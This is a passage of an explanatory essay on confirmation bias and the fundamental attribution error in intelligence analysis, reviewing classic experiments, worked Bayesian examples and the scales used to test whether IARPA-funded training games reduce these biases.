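# Confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error in analysts' reasoning, and whether training games reduce them

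## What analysts do, and how mental shortcuts can mislead them

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis one already holds. The fundamental attribution error, also known as correspondence bias, is the tendency to explain a person's behaviour too much by their character and too little by their situation. Both can affect anyone who judges from incomplete evidence, including doctors and investors, but they have drawn particular attention in intelligence work. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called Sirius to fund video games meant to reduce these two biases and four others. Whether a game can reduce them in working professionals depends on what counts as an error in their work and how researchers measure improvement.

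### The analyst's task

An intelligence analyst takes what a government knows about a foreign matter and writes a judgement of what has happened, why, and what will probably come next. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), the main missions of the intelligence agencies are to reduce uncertainty and to warn of possible threats. According to *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), analysts assess evidence that may be false, infer causes, explain the behaviour of people and the actions of states, estimate probabilities, and evaluate their own and their colleagues' analyses. Much of the evidence they want is missing, and some of what they have may be deliberately false, because the people they study have good reason to mislead them. Davis (1999), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA*, describes the typical problem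 as one of ambiguous information, several players and changing circumstances.

Analysts also often don't find out whether they were right, which makes it hard to improve with experience. Fischhoff (1985), in *Prejudices about Bias*, lists four conditions for learning good judgement on the job: plenty of practice on similar tasks, outcomes clear enough to score, rewards tied to performance, and an open admission that one has something to learn. US weather forecasters who give a probability of rain meet all four. They find out quickly and unambiguously how they did, and when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

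An analyst who puts a 70% chance on an attack within six months gets much poorer feedback. The situation may never recur in the same form, and the warning may itself prevent the attack by leading a government to reinforce its border. Superiors may also reward an expert for bringing good news or for leaving plans undisturbed. Fischhoff raises this problem for experts in general, and it seems to apply closely to intelligence. The same 2011 National Academies report recommended evaluations of analytic work partly because they would give analysts feedback they otherwise lack.

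### Heuristics, biases and the standard of comparison

Analysts rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. In their classic 1974 account, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman explain the idea with eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity because distant objects look less sharp than near ones. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The same rule that works on an ordinary day causes these errors, and anyone who knows the weather can predict their direction.

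A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement, measured against a stated standard such as logic, probability or the facts. Systematic errors tend in the same direction, so they do not cancel out over many judgements. Without a stated standard, people's judgements may differ, but none can be called an error. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, distinguish biases of coherence, where a person's judgements contradict each other or the rules of probability, from biases of correspondence, where the judgements misrepresent the world.

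One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how a standard from probability theory works. They gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. They told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

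odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sketch would be for an engineer than for a lawyer. The sketch is the same in both conditions, so its likelihood ratio cancels when one condition is compared with the other. What remains is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4: the odds on "engineer" should be more than five times higher in the first condition. Participants gave essentially the same answers in both. They did know how to use the proportions, because without any sketch they answered 70% and 30% correctly. But when they read a sketch written to carry no relevant information at all, they answered 50% whatever the group's make-up. They were judging by how well the person resembled a typical engineer or lawyer, and resemblance does not depend on how many engineers are in the group.

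*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) brought this research to intelligence analysts. Heuer based the book on articles he wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In its chapter on cognitive biases (CIA, 1999), he distinguishes them from biases that come from culture, organisation or self-interest. Cognitive biases arise from the way people process information, so even an analyst with no stake in the answer can have them. Heuer compares them to optical illusions, which remain compelling even when the viewer knows how they work, and concludes that awareness of a bias does not by itself make a judgement more accurate.

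Heuer's case for applying laboratory results to analysts is weaker. He argues that most of the people in the experiments were experts doing realistic tasks, and adds that he had repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers. But some well-known demonstrations used undergraduates, and the fact that classes of CIA analysts found the ideas "relevant and enlightening" is weak evidence of how often those analysts made the errors. Heuer also cautions that such experiments can support claims about a group's tendencies but do not show that any particular analyst is biased.

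Other researchers object to the emphasis on error. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, describe heuristics as fast, frugal and accurate strategies that help people decide under uncertainty, which they distinguish from calculable risk. They ask when a given heuristic performs well, a line of research known as ecological rationality.

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests, since Tversky and Kahneman also thought heuristics "quite useful" in general. They differ over how often the shortcuts fail outside the laboratory, and over whether probability theory is a fair standard when nobody can work out the odds. On the first point, Fischhoff, who belongs to Tversky and Kahneman's tradition, concedes that experimenters can find the circumstances in which a heuristic produces bias but not how common those circumstances are, so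 they cannot say how good people's judgement is overall. The second point bears directly on intelligence, because the engineers and lawyers come from a group of known size, while no such group exists for the question of whether a particular government will go to war. It therefore seems most sensible to treat a heuristic failure as a shortcut used where it does not fit. Training that only taught analysts to distrust their shortcuts would slow them down and make them miss some correct answers.

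### Both biases in one invented case

Suppose a foreign general moves three brigades close to a border, and an analyst has two days to explain why. The general's circumstances might explain the move. The capital may have ordered it, floods may have closed the usual training ground, or the army across the border may have moved first. But the analyst has read the general's speeches, and she concludes that he moved the troops because he is aggressive and wants a war. If most generals in his position would have moved their troops too, she has made the fundamental attribution error.

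She now has a hypothesis, and she looks for evidence to support it. She asks for satellite images of fuel depots and field hospitals, finds both, and counts them in favour of an attack. A large exercise would also need fuel and medical tents, so the images hardly help her tell the two explanations apart. She does not check whether the same brigades came to the same place last autumn, which might have counted against her view. Confirmation bias has affected both how she searches for evidence and how she weighs it.

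Each error makes the other worse. The analyst bases her hypothesis on an assumption about the general's character, then searches for and finds material that appears to confirm it. When the general makes a conciliatory statement, she can dismiss it as deceit, since she would expect a hostile man to lie. By this stage, almost nothing he does could change her mind. An official commission found a comparable pattern in how US analysts handled evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

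Her conclusion may still be correct. If the general has attacked twice before after moves like this one, his record is evidence, and the shortcut of judging by his character would serve her well. The outcome does not settle how well she reasoned, because, as Fischhoff points out, good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones can turn out well by luck. Anyone who wants to measure bias therefore has to look at how people seek and weigh evidence, or set them problems with a defensible right answer.

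### Three routes to better decisions

Researchers call any attempt to reduce a cognitive bias "debiasing." Morewedge and colleagues group these attempts into changing incentives, changing how the decision is presented, and training.

Incentives can have large effects on behaviour. When researchers halved the price of fresh fruit in a group of school cafeterias, sales rose fourfold. Incentives can also backfire. When Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, because they now treated lateness as something they could pay for rather than as rudeness. Incentives may also fail to improve judgement, because people who do not know how they are biased may apply the wrong method with more effort when the stakes rise. An analyst promised a bonus for accuracy, for example, might simply look harder for evidence of the attack she already expected.

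The second way to reduce bias is to change how a question is presented, or the procedure for answering it, rather than the person answering. Most people think that improving a car from 34 to 50 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 16 to 20. Over 100 miles, the first change saves about 0.9 gallons and the second saves 1.25, which people see more easily when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles. An intelligence agency could similarly require analysts to enter two rival explanations on a form before a report goes out. Such changes are inexpensive, but critics object that they tend to reduce bias in one context at a time, and an analyst's questions keep changing.

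Training is attractive for that reason, as people could in principle take a trained habit of mind from one problem to the next. Fischhoff, in *Debiasing*, a review chapter of 1982, arranged the possible training into four steps of increasing effort, which later researchers still use. For the analyst in the invented case they might look like this:

1. Warn of the bias. An instructor tells her that judgements about foreign leaders are prone to error, without saying what kind.
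2. Teach its direction. The instructor explains that people usually overrate character and underrate circumstances.
3. Give feedback. She works through ten past cases and learns that she blamed character in eight of them, although circumstances explained most of those eight.
4. Coach at length. She practises on many cases, with feedback each time, and learns methods such as listing the pressures on a leader before judging the leader's motives.

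The early results were poor. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, summarise Fischhoff's review as finding minimal success for the first three steps and only moderate improvement even from intensive, personal feedback. Heuer's comparison with optical illusions would lead one to expect roughly this. People also tend to believe they are less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot, so they can easily assume that a general warning applies to their colleagues. Fischhoff himself was more hopeful in 1985, writing that training does work, particularly when the trainers understand how people think about the task. His evidence came largely from work on overconfidence and on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one could have foreseen an outcome, so it is not direct evidence about confirmation bias or the fundamental attribution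 error.

Fischhoff also reports a reason to be cautious about lower bias scores, which are good news only if people's understanding has improved too. He and two colleagues had found that people paid more attention to statistical information they had been neglecting if they first imagined how they would have answered had it been different. In a later study, he and Maya Bar-Hillel found that the same exercise also made people pay more attention to information they had been right to ignore. The exercise had apparently just disrupted their usual way of answering.

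### Reading the results: effect size, retention and transfer

Studies of training usually report their results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores:

*d* = (average of the untrained group − average of the trained group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a questionnaire scores people's bias from 0 to 100. Untrained people average 50, trained people average 40, and the standard deviation, or how far individual scores typically lie from the average, is 20. Then *d* is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

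| Effect size *d* | Conventional label | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person beats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 58% |
| 0.5 | medium | 69% |
| 0.8 | large | 79% |

The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. With a *d* of 0.8, a randomly chosen trained person will score better than a randomly chosen untrained person about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

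The value of *d* also depends on who took part, because some groups' scores vary more than others'. The same ten-point difference gives a *d* of 1.0 in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. Some researchers instead report a percentage reduction, which in this example is 20% (from 50 to 40) whatever the spread, so the two figures are not interchangeable. Both describe answers to a questionnaire, and neither measures how well those answers predict an analyst's reports.

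Retention is how much of a training effect remains after a delay. If *d* is 0.8 on the day of the training and 0.4 two months later, half of the effect remains. Transfer is a training effect that appears in tasks or settings unlike those used in the training. An analyst shows transfer if she practises reasoning about generals and then reasons better about a central bank's interest-rate decision.

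Skill in one kind of judgement has proved hard to transfer to others. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with full feedback after every session. The participants improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Professional experience shows similar limits. Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated on rain, are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. Physicians, like patients, change their preferences between equivalent treatments when the description gives survival rates instead of death rates.

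Soll and colleagues cite work in which people learned statistical principles in the laboratory and applied them to new topics, but this transfer faded over weeks. A test of transfer on the day of training can therefore make the benefit look more durable than it is.

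## Confirmation bias: laboratory tasks and scoring scales

Psychologists call several habits "confirmation bias", and a test that detects one of them can miss the others. Nickerson (1998) reviewed the experiments on them in *Confirmation Bias*. The analyst in the invented case showed three of these habits. In biased search, a person looks mainly for evidence that would support the hypothesis. In biased weighing, she has evidence on both sides and gives too much weight to the supporting part. In biased interpretation, she reads ambiguous evidence as support.

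Nickerson does not count deliberate one-sidedness as confirmation bias. A prosecutor who presents only the evidence of guilt is doing her job, whereas confirmation bias is a selectiveness that people do not notice in themselves. He also reports that the bias appears even when people have nothing at stake. In the best-known experiment on the subject, people appeared to protect a guess about a series of numbers, though they had less obvious reason to do so than to protect a cherished belief.

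### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after each set whether it fitted. They had up to 45 minutes and were asked to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. They kept a written record as they went, so poor memory could not explain their mistakes.

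The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students first guessed a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", and might then test it with 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. Any set that fits the narrower rule also fits the real one, so Wason kept answering yes and the student grew more confident in a wrong answer. Only a set that broke the student's rule and still got a yes, such as 1, 2, 10, could expose the mistake.

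Six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one announced none. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing, while the 22 tried fewer than four. The six also tried about 1.8 sets that conflicted with their written reasons for every set that agreed with them, compared with about 0.2 among the 22. Fifteen of the 22 tried no conflicting sets at all. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

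The experiment clearly shows that many intelligent people stop testing too early, but their choice of sets is weaker evidence of what they were trying to do. Nickerson recounts Wetherick's (1962) objection that a student who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to support "increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers", and the choice looks the same in both cases. Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood the idea of trying to prove a hypothesis wrong and many did not. Farris and Revlin, in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, object instead that people can solve the problem without trying to disconfirm anything. They present evidence that people test their hypotheses by counterfactual reasoning, that is, by reasoning from an assumption they take to be false, and they consider this strategy rational.

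A small change to the task makes it much easier. In a version by Tweney and colleagues (1980), the experimenter sorted each set of numbers into one of two classes with made-up names, "DAX" and "MED", instead of answering yes or no. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else, so the logic was the same. Participants were even less inclined to try sets that they expected to fall outside their rule, yet they did far better. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and looked for examples of it too. This suggests that people may fail the original task more because they have no second hypothesis than because they are unwilling to challenge the first. In the invented case, the analyst might have checked where the brigades were last autumn if she had written down "routine exercise" as a second explanation to find evidence for.

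### When looking for positive cases is the better test

The most influential criticism of the early research is Klayman and Ha's *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). They argue that people in these experiments mostly follow a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts that something will occur, or where that thing is known to have occurred. Wason's students did this when they tried sets that fitted the rule they had guessed. Klayman and Ha say this is often a good way to find out that one is wrong.

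Their argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": examining cases that a person expects to lack the property, and examining the cases most likely to prove her wrong. The two are equivalent in the 2-4-6 task because Wason designed it so that every set that fits the student's rule also fits the true one. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed "increasing by two" could have tried sets outside her rule forever without finding her mistake. She would have found it by trying 1, 3, 5, which is a positive test.

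Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which situation they are in, but they often have some idea how common their target is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cargo ships carry smuggled weapons, and an analyst uses a rule that flags 100 ships, 60 of them correctly. The rule therefore flags 40 innocent ships and misses 40 smugglers. She has a 40% chance of discovering a mistake if she searches a flagged ship, but only about a 4% chance (40 in 900) if she searches an unflagged one.

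When a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as really exist, as this one does, Klayman and Ha's algebra reduces to

chance that a positive test finds an error ÷ chance that a negative test finds one = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the share of all cases that have the property. With *p* at 0.1 the ratio is 9, as in the ships example. The positive test is better whenever *p* is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rarer than that. Schizophrenia, one of their examples, affects less than 1% of the population. The same reasoning favours starting from known cases. An analyst can learn more by checking whether known smugglers fit her rule than by checking ships known to be innocent.

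The strategy fails when the hypothesis is too narrow, because every positive test succeeds and the error stays hidden, as it did for Wason's students. An analyst who believes that a group smuggles weapons only by sea, when it also uses lorries, will not discover the mistake by searching ships. The strategy also fails when missed cases do more harm than false alarms. Klayman and Ha give the example of a serious communicable disease, where doctors should re-examine people who have tested negative to find the infections they missed. Warning of an attack is a similar problem, since a surprise attack usually harms a government more than an unnecessary alert.

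Sometimes only positive cases are available. A university admissions panel can see how its accepted students perform, but it never learns how the rejected ones would have done, so it can discover that it was too generous but not that it was too strict. Positive tests may also produce results that a rival hypothesis predicts just as well.

Klayman and Ha think people use positive tests by default, without working any of this out, especially when a task is abstract or demanding, and keep using them because they usually work. The habit is therefore a heuristic in the sense used above, and it is hard to call it a bias without knowing the problem. Klayman and Ha's defence applies to the choice of which cases to examine, but it does not excuse explaining away contrary evidence.

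### Cards, cakes and interview questions

Wason's second famous task, published in the later 1960s, uses four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants say which cards they must turn over to test this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows a vowel or a consonant behind an even number.

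Researchers have often taken this as another case of people seeking confirmation, but Nickerson points out that the A card can refute the rule and that people choose it at least as often as the 4. Someone who wanted to avoid refutation would choose only B and 4. Other researchers have suggested that people pick the cards named in the rule, or that they read "if" as "if and only if".

Participants may also think the question is about cards in general, in which case the 7 may not be worth turning over. Similarly, questioning people without secret radios would be a poor way to test the claim that every spy owns one, because nearly everyone lacks a secret radio and hardly any of those people are spies.

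People do much better on the four-card task when its content is familiar. When Griggs and Cox (1982) asked people to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, far more of them correctly chose to check the beer drinkers and the people under 19. Nickerson concludes that confirmation bias is one of several influences on people's choices in the task. That seems fair, and it makes the task weaker evidence for the bias than its fame suggests.

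In Tschirgi's cake problem (1980), a baker changes three ingredients at once, the cake turns out well, and he thinks the honey is responsible. The informative test is to replace the honey and keep everything else the same. But if he wants another good cake, he has a reason to keep the honey and vary the other ingredients. If the cake had been bad, the same wish would lead him to replace the honey, which is also the informative test. Klayman and Ha report that Tschirgi's results fit this pattern, in which people try to repeat good results and avoid bad ones when a test brings rewards as well as information. Keeping the honey after a good cake is a poor test of its effect, but it may be sensible for a baker who wants good cakes. An official who keeps a policy that seems to be working faces the same conflict, and calling this choice biased assumes that the official's only aim was to learn.

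The task closest to an analyst's work comes from Snyder and Swann (1978). They asked some participants to find out whether a person they were about to meet was an extrovert, and others whether the person was an introvert. Participants chose their questions from a list. Both groups tended to choose questions that people normally ask someone already known to have the trait in question. Those testing for extroversion, for example, often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party.

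Almost anyone can answer that question, and Swann and colleagues later found that introverts and extroverts answer such questions similarly. The interviewer then hears about party games and concludes that she has met an extrovert. Klayman and Ha say the mistake was choosing a question that cannot separate the two types. Asking about extroverted behaviour is a positive test and could have worked with a different question. In later studies that offered better questions, people chose reasonably informative ones, although they still preferred those to which "yes" would support the hypothesis, such as asking a suspected introvert whether she was shy.

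Preferring questions to which "yes" supports one's theory carries a risk, because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer seems to assume. Nickerson cites several studies of this tendency. An interrogator who asks a source only such questions may hear "yes" because the source is being polite or is afraid.

### Weighing and interpreting evidence

To study bias in interpretation rather than search, researchers give everyone the same material and vary what people believe beforehand. Darley and Gross (1983) showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test, after leading one group to think she came from a well-off family and the other to think she came from a poor one. The first group rated her ability above her school grade, and the second rated it below.

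Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied beliefs that people already held by giving the same evidence to supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Nickerson summarises the finding: people with opposing views can examine identical evidence and both find reasons to hold their opinions more strongly. This is probably the result that most resembles a dispute between two analysts, but it is difficult to score because it can be reasonable to doubt a surprising report more than an expected one. If a thermometer in London reads 60°C, most people rightly suspect the thermometer. A person with good grounds for an opinion may likewise be right to examine contrary studies more critically, so growing disagreement does not prove that either side reasoned badly.

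Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by using evidence whose correct weight they can calculate. Peterson and DuCharme (1967) asked people to judge which of two urns a series of coloured chips came from. They arranged the draws so that the first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other equally strongly. After all 60, participants still leaned towards the urn that the first 30 had favoured. This was a clear error, because the order of the chips carried no information.

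In related experiments, people drew beads whose colour was equally likely under both of the hypotheses they were considering. The beads therefore gave no evidence for either hypothesis, but drawing them could still make people more confident in the one they already favoured. Similarly, a shopper who prefers one brand can come to prefer it more after learning that it has a feature the rival brand also has. Describing these errors exactly requires a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence supports one hypothesis over another.

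### Diagnosticity: a worked example

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence distinguishes one hypothesis from another, measured by the likelihood ratio introduced earlier. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not help in choosing between them. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the evidence should change one's mind.

Suppose the analyst begins undecided about the general's brigades, with a probability of 0.5 for an attack and 0.5 for an exercise. She receives three reports, of fuel depots, field hospitals and heavy radio traffic. Each has a probability of 0.9 if an attack is coming and 0.8 if the brigades are on exercise. Then she learns that the soldiers' leave has not been cancelled, which has a probability of 0.2 before an attack and 0.6 during an exercise. Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives:

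| Report | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fuel depots | 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Field hospitals | 1.125 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| Radio traffic | 1.125 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Leave not cancelled | 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Three reports that all "fit" an attack raise its probability by only nine percentage points, to about 0.59. The report about leave then lowers it to about 0.32. An analyst who just counts the reports for and against an attack has three for and one against, and she would probably feel more certain of an attack than when she started. She should end at about 0.32 whatever order the reports arrive in.

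The analyst can make this error without being attached to her theory. She asks whether she would expect to see each of the three reports if an attack were coming. The answer is yes each time, which seems to support her theory, but she doesn't ask a second question, whether she would expect to see the same reports during an exercise. Psychologists call the habit of leaving out this question pseudodiagnosticity. Nickerson reports an argument by Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom (1983) that it accounts for much of what others had called confirmation bias. If they are right, training should teach people to ask the second question, and urging them to keep an open mind will do little.

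Real analysts would have to estimate the likelihoods themselves, perhaps badly. The multiplication also assumes that the reports are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. If the depots, the hospitals and the radio traffic all belong to one supply column, they should count as closer to one report than to three, and the probability should rise even less. But even with rough estimates, the analyst would see which of her four reports matters most.

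### How trainers score a person

The developers of the training games scored players in different ways. *Game-based Training to Mitigate Three Forms of Cognitive Bias* (Clegg, Martey and colleagues, 2014) has the scale that is simplest to follow, adapted from a task that Cook and Smallman devised for a study of intelligence analysis. Participants read seven short scenarios, including one in which they are considering a trip to an invented country where they do not speak the language but would not have to pay the airfare. In some scenarios they are given a hypothesis, and in others they choose between two, such as going and not going. They then rate how important it would be to ask each of six questions, from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (extremely important). Three of the questions are meant to find support for the chosen option, and the other three to find reasons against it.

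The researchers average the ratings for each kind of question, convert both averages to a scale from 0 to 100, and subtract:

adjusted rating = (average rating − 1) ÷ 6 × 100

bias score = adjusted rating of confirming questions − adjusted rating of disconfirming questions

Someone who gives the confirming questions an average of 5.5 and the disconfirming ones an average of 4.0 has adjusted ratings of 75 and 50, and so a bias score of 25. A score of 0 means equal ratings, and a negative score means the person rated the disconfirming questions higher. A score of 25 is typical. Twenty people who took the test twice without any training averaged 24.4 the first time and 24.7 the second, so practice alone did not lower their scores.

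The scale is reliable enough to compare the averages of large groups, but not to label one analyst as more biased than a colleague. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people who score high on some items also score high on the rest. For this scale it was .59 before training, .67 immediately afterwards and .73 eight weeks later. The 20 people's two scores correlated at .69. Before training, people's confirmation bias scores were almost unrelated to their scores for the fundamental attribution error. The two biases may reinforce each other in a single judgement, as in the case of the general, but a person prone to one is apparently no more likely to be prone to the other, at least on these questionnaires.

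In *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*, Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2017) modelled a second scale on Rassin's (2010) Test Strategy Scale. Each item describes a scenario and offers confirming and disconfirming questions that someone might ask about it. All the questions are legitimate and relevant, so participants cannot do well merely by rejecting silly options. Scores run from 0 to 28, and a higher score means less bias, unlike in Clegg and colleagues' scoring. Before training, participants averaged about 10. Reliability was .74 at the first test and between .90 and .92 at the three later ones.

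Answers on both scales became more consistent after training. People may have learned a single rule, such as "choose some questions from each side", and applied it to every item. That would be a real effect of the training, but it would not show that they had become better at recognising useful evidence.

Morewedge and colleagues built a broader scale from six existing tasks. Four are described above: Wason's number sets, his cards, the Tschirgi-style search for a cause, and Snyder and Swann's interview questions. The fifth asks people to choose between a person described colourfully and one described blandly. The colourful person can seem both more confident and more insecure than the bland one, because people look for features that match whichever word is in the question.

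In the sixth task, people judge whether two things go together. Suppose clashes occurred on a border in 8 of the 12 months with military exercises and in 4 of the 6 months without them. The rate is two-thirds in both cases, so there is no connection, but people notice the 8 months that had both. In the studies of such judgements that Klayman and Ha review, people give the most weight to cases where both things are present and the least to cases where both are absent.

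Morewedge and colleagues tested a large pool of questions on 310 online workers and removed the questions whose scores agreed poorly with the rest. They divided the remaining 84 into three matched sets of 28, so that each participant could answer new questions before training, just after it and two months later. Scores run from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all biased). Reliability was .73 at the first two tests and .76 at the third.

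Their game taught only three of the six tasks, so the team could check whether any improvement extended to the others. It taught the interview questions, the search for a cause and one of Wason's tasks. It is unclear which Wason task was taught, because the article gives the date of the number task, while its supplement gives that date for the card task.

| Scale | What people do at each test | Range | Reliability | Form of bias |
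|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg and colleagues | Rate six questions in each of seven scenarios | −100 to 100; higher is more biased | .59 to .73 | Search |
| Dunbar and colleagues, after Rassin | Choose questions to ask in three scenarios | 0 to 28; higher is less biased | .74 to .92 | Search |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Answer 28 questions of six kinds | 0 to 100; higher is more biased | .73 to .76 | Mostly search, some weighing |

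All three scales mainly measure how people search for information. None of them tests how people interpret an ambiguous report, the way Darley and Gross did with the videotape. An analyst who asks balanced questions but dismisses every unwelcome answer as deception could score very well on the first two scales.

### Is equal weight the right standard?

Clegg and colleagues' formula gives the ideal score, zero, to a person who rates the confirming and disconfirming questions as equally important. This standard is right only if the two kinds of question are equally diagnostic. Suppose the analyst starts with a 0.5 probability of an attack and can ask whether the brigades have drawn live ammunition. If the probability of a yes is 0.9 before an attack and 0.1 during an exercise, a yes raises her estimate to 0.9 and a no lowers it to 0.1. She could also ask whether the general still plans to attend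 a parade next month. If the probability of a yes is 0.5 before an attack and 0.6 during an exercise, either answer moves her estimate by only about five percentage points.

She would be right to rate the first question 7 and the second 2. But the first counts as confirming, because it is about something she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true, and the second counts as disconfirming. Her bias score on these two ratings would be 100 − 17, or 83, more than three times the untrained group's average. A colleague who rated both questions 7, or both 1, would score 0, meaning no bias, even without thinking about either question.

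The example also shows that "confirming question" is a doubtful label. A "no" to the question about ammunition would be the strongest evidence the analyst could hope to get against an attack. Klayman and Ha's distinction applies here too, since a question about what the hypothesis predicts may be the one most likely to refute it.

In practice the scale may be fairer than this, because differences in diagnosticity could cancel out over 42 questions. If the confirming questions are no more informative on average than the others, a group average of 24 does indicate a bias. But Clegg and colleagues classify the questions by the side they support and do not report how diagnostic each one is, so it is hard to know how much of the 24 is error. Their game also used a picture of scales to teach players to balance confirming against disconfirming evidence. A player who remembered the picture could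 lower her score by evening out her ratings, even if she could not tell a useful question from a useless one.

Some of Morewedge and colleagues' tasks have firmer standards. Anyone can calculate the right answers to the questions about whether two things go together. The same is true of the questions about finding a cause, provided that participants are trying to learn what the cause is rather than to bake a good cake. The card task also has a right answer if participants understand that the rule applies only to the four cards.

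A stricter test would state the likelihoods, or use scenarios in which they are obvious, and would include some items where the confirming question is more useful. Those items would distinguish people who had learned to judge diagnosticity from people who had only learned to distrust confirming questions. The second group would reject the more useful question, much like the participants in Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel's study who began to use information they had been right to ignore.

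## The fundamental attribution error: laboratory tasks and scoring scales

An analyst's first hypothesis about a foreign leader is often a judgement of the leader's character. To study how people reach such judgements, psychologists tell participants what someone did and what pressure that person was under, then see whether participants still draw a conclusion about the person. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) describes four standard versions of this task, in which participants judge a person's attitudes, abilities, emotions or morals.

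The moral version uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many people followed instructions to give another person what they believed were severe electric shocks. Miller and colleagues (1974) had participants read how strongly the setting affected behaviour in such experiments, but participants still thought badly of the characters of people who had obeyed to the end. The other three versions allow a more exact comparison, because the researchers varied the pressure or randomly chose who would be under it.

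### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, reported three experiments in which students read or heard someone's opinions on a controversial topic and estimated that person's true attitude. In the first, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, supposedly by another student. As Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, a teaching page, explains, some readers learned that the writer had chosen the side freely, and others that the course instructor had assigned it. Their estimates could run from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), and averaged:

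| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The famous result is the 21-point gap in the bottom row. If an assigned essay is no evidence of its writer's views, readers should have given the same estimate whichever side it took. But the gap was only half as large as for freely chosen essays, so the readers had clearly taken the assignment into account. They had also reasoned sensibly about which views were likely, since learning that the writer had a choice changed their estimates by about 15 points for the pro-Castro essay and only 5 for the anti-Castro one. Jones and Harris had predicted this difference, because a free choice is stronger evidence about a person when few people would make it.

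Researchers have replicated the effect for more than 30 years and with other topics, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*. The size of the readers' error is harder to determine because Jones and Harris had no record of the writers' real attitudes to compare with the estimates, and even an assigned essay may be some evidence of its writer's attitude.

### The quiz game

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) avoided that difficulty by pairing students and randomly deciding who would ask questions and who would answer. The questioner wrote ten difficult questions on any subjects she knew about, and the contestant typically got about four right. Both then rated their own and each other's general knowledge on a 100-point scale. Contestants gave the questioner an average of 67 and themselves 41. Observers who watched a re-enactment gave the questioner 82 and the contestant 49. Questioners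 rated the two about equally, giving themselves 54 and the contestant 51.

The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the questioners as a group should have known about as much as the contestants. A large gap between the average ratings is therefore an error, no matter how much anyone thinks a good question reveals about its writer. The questioner could ask about her hobbies and never had to show what she didn't know. A minister who sets the agenda for a meeting has a similar advantage over a visiting diplomat.

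An Australian study, *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), replicated the effect but suggested instead that contestants praise the questioner because modesty is polite. This could account for some of the contestants' ratings, but it explains the observers' ratings less well, because observers were not rating themselves and still produced the largest gap.

### Mental load and correction

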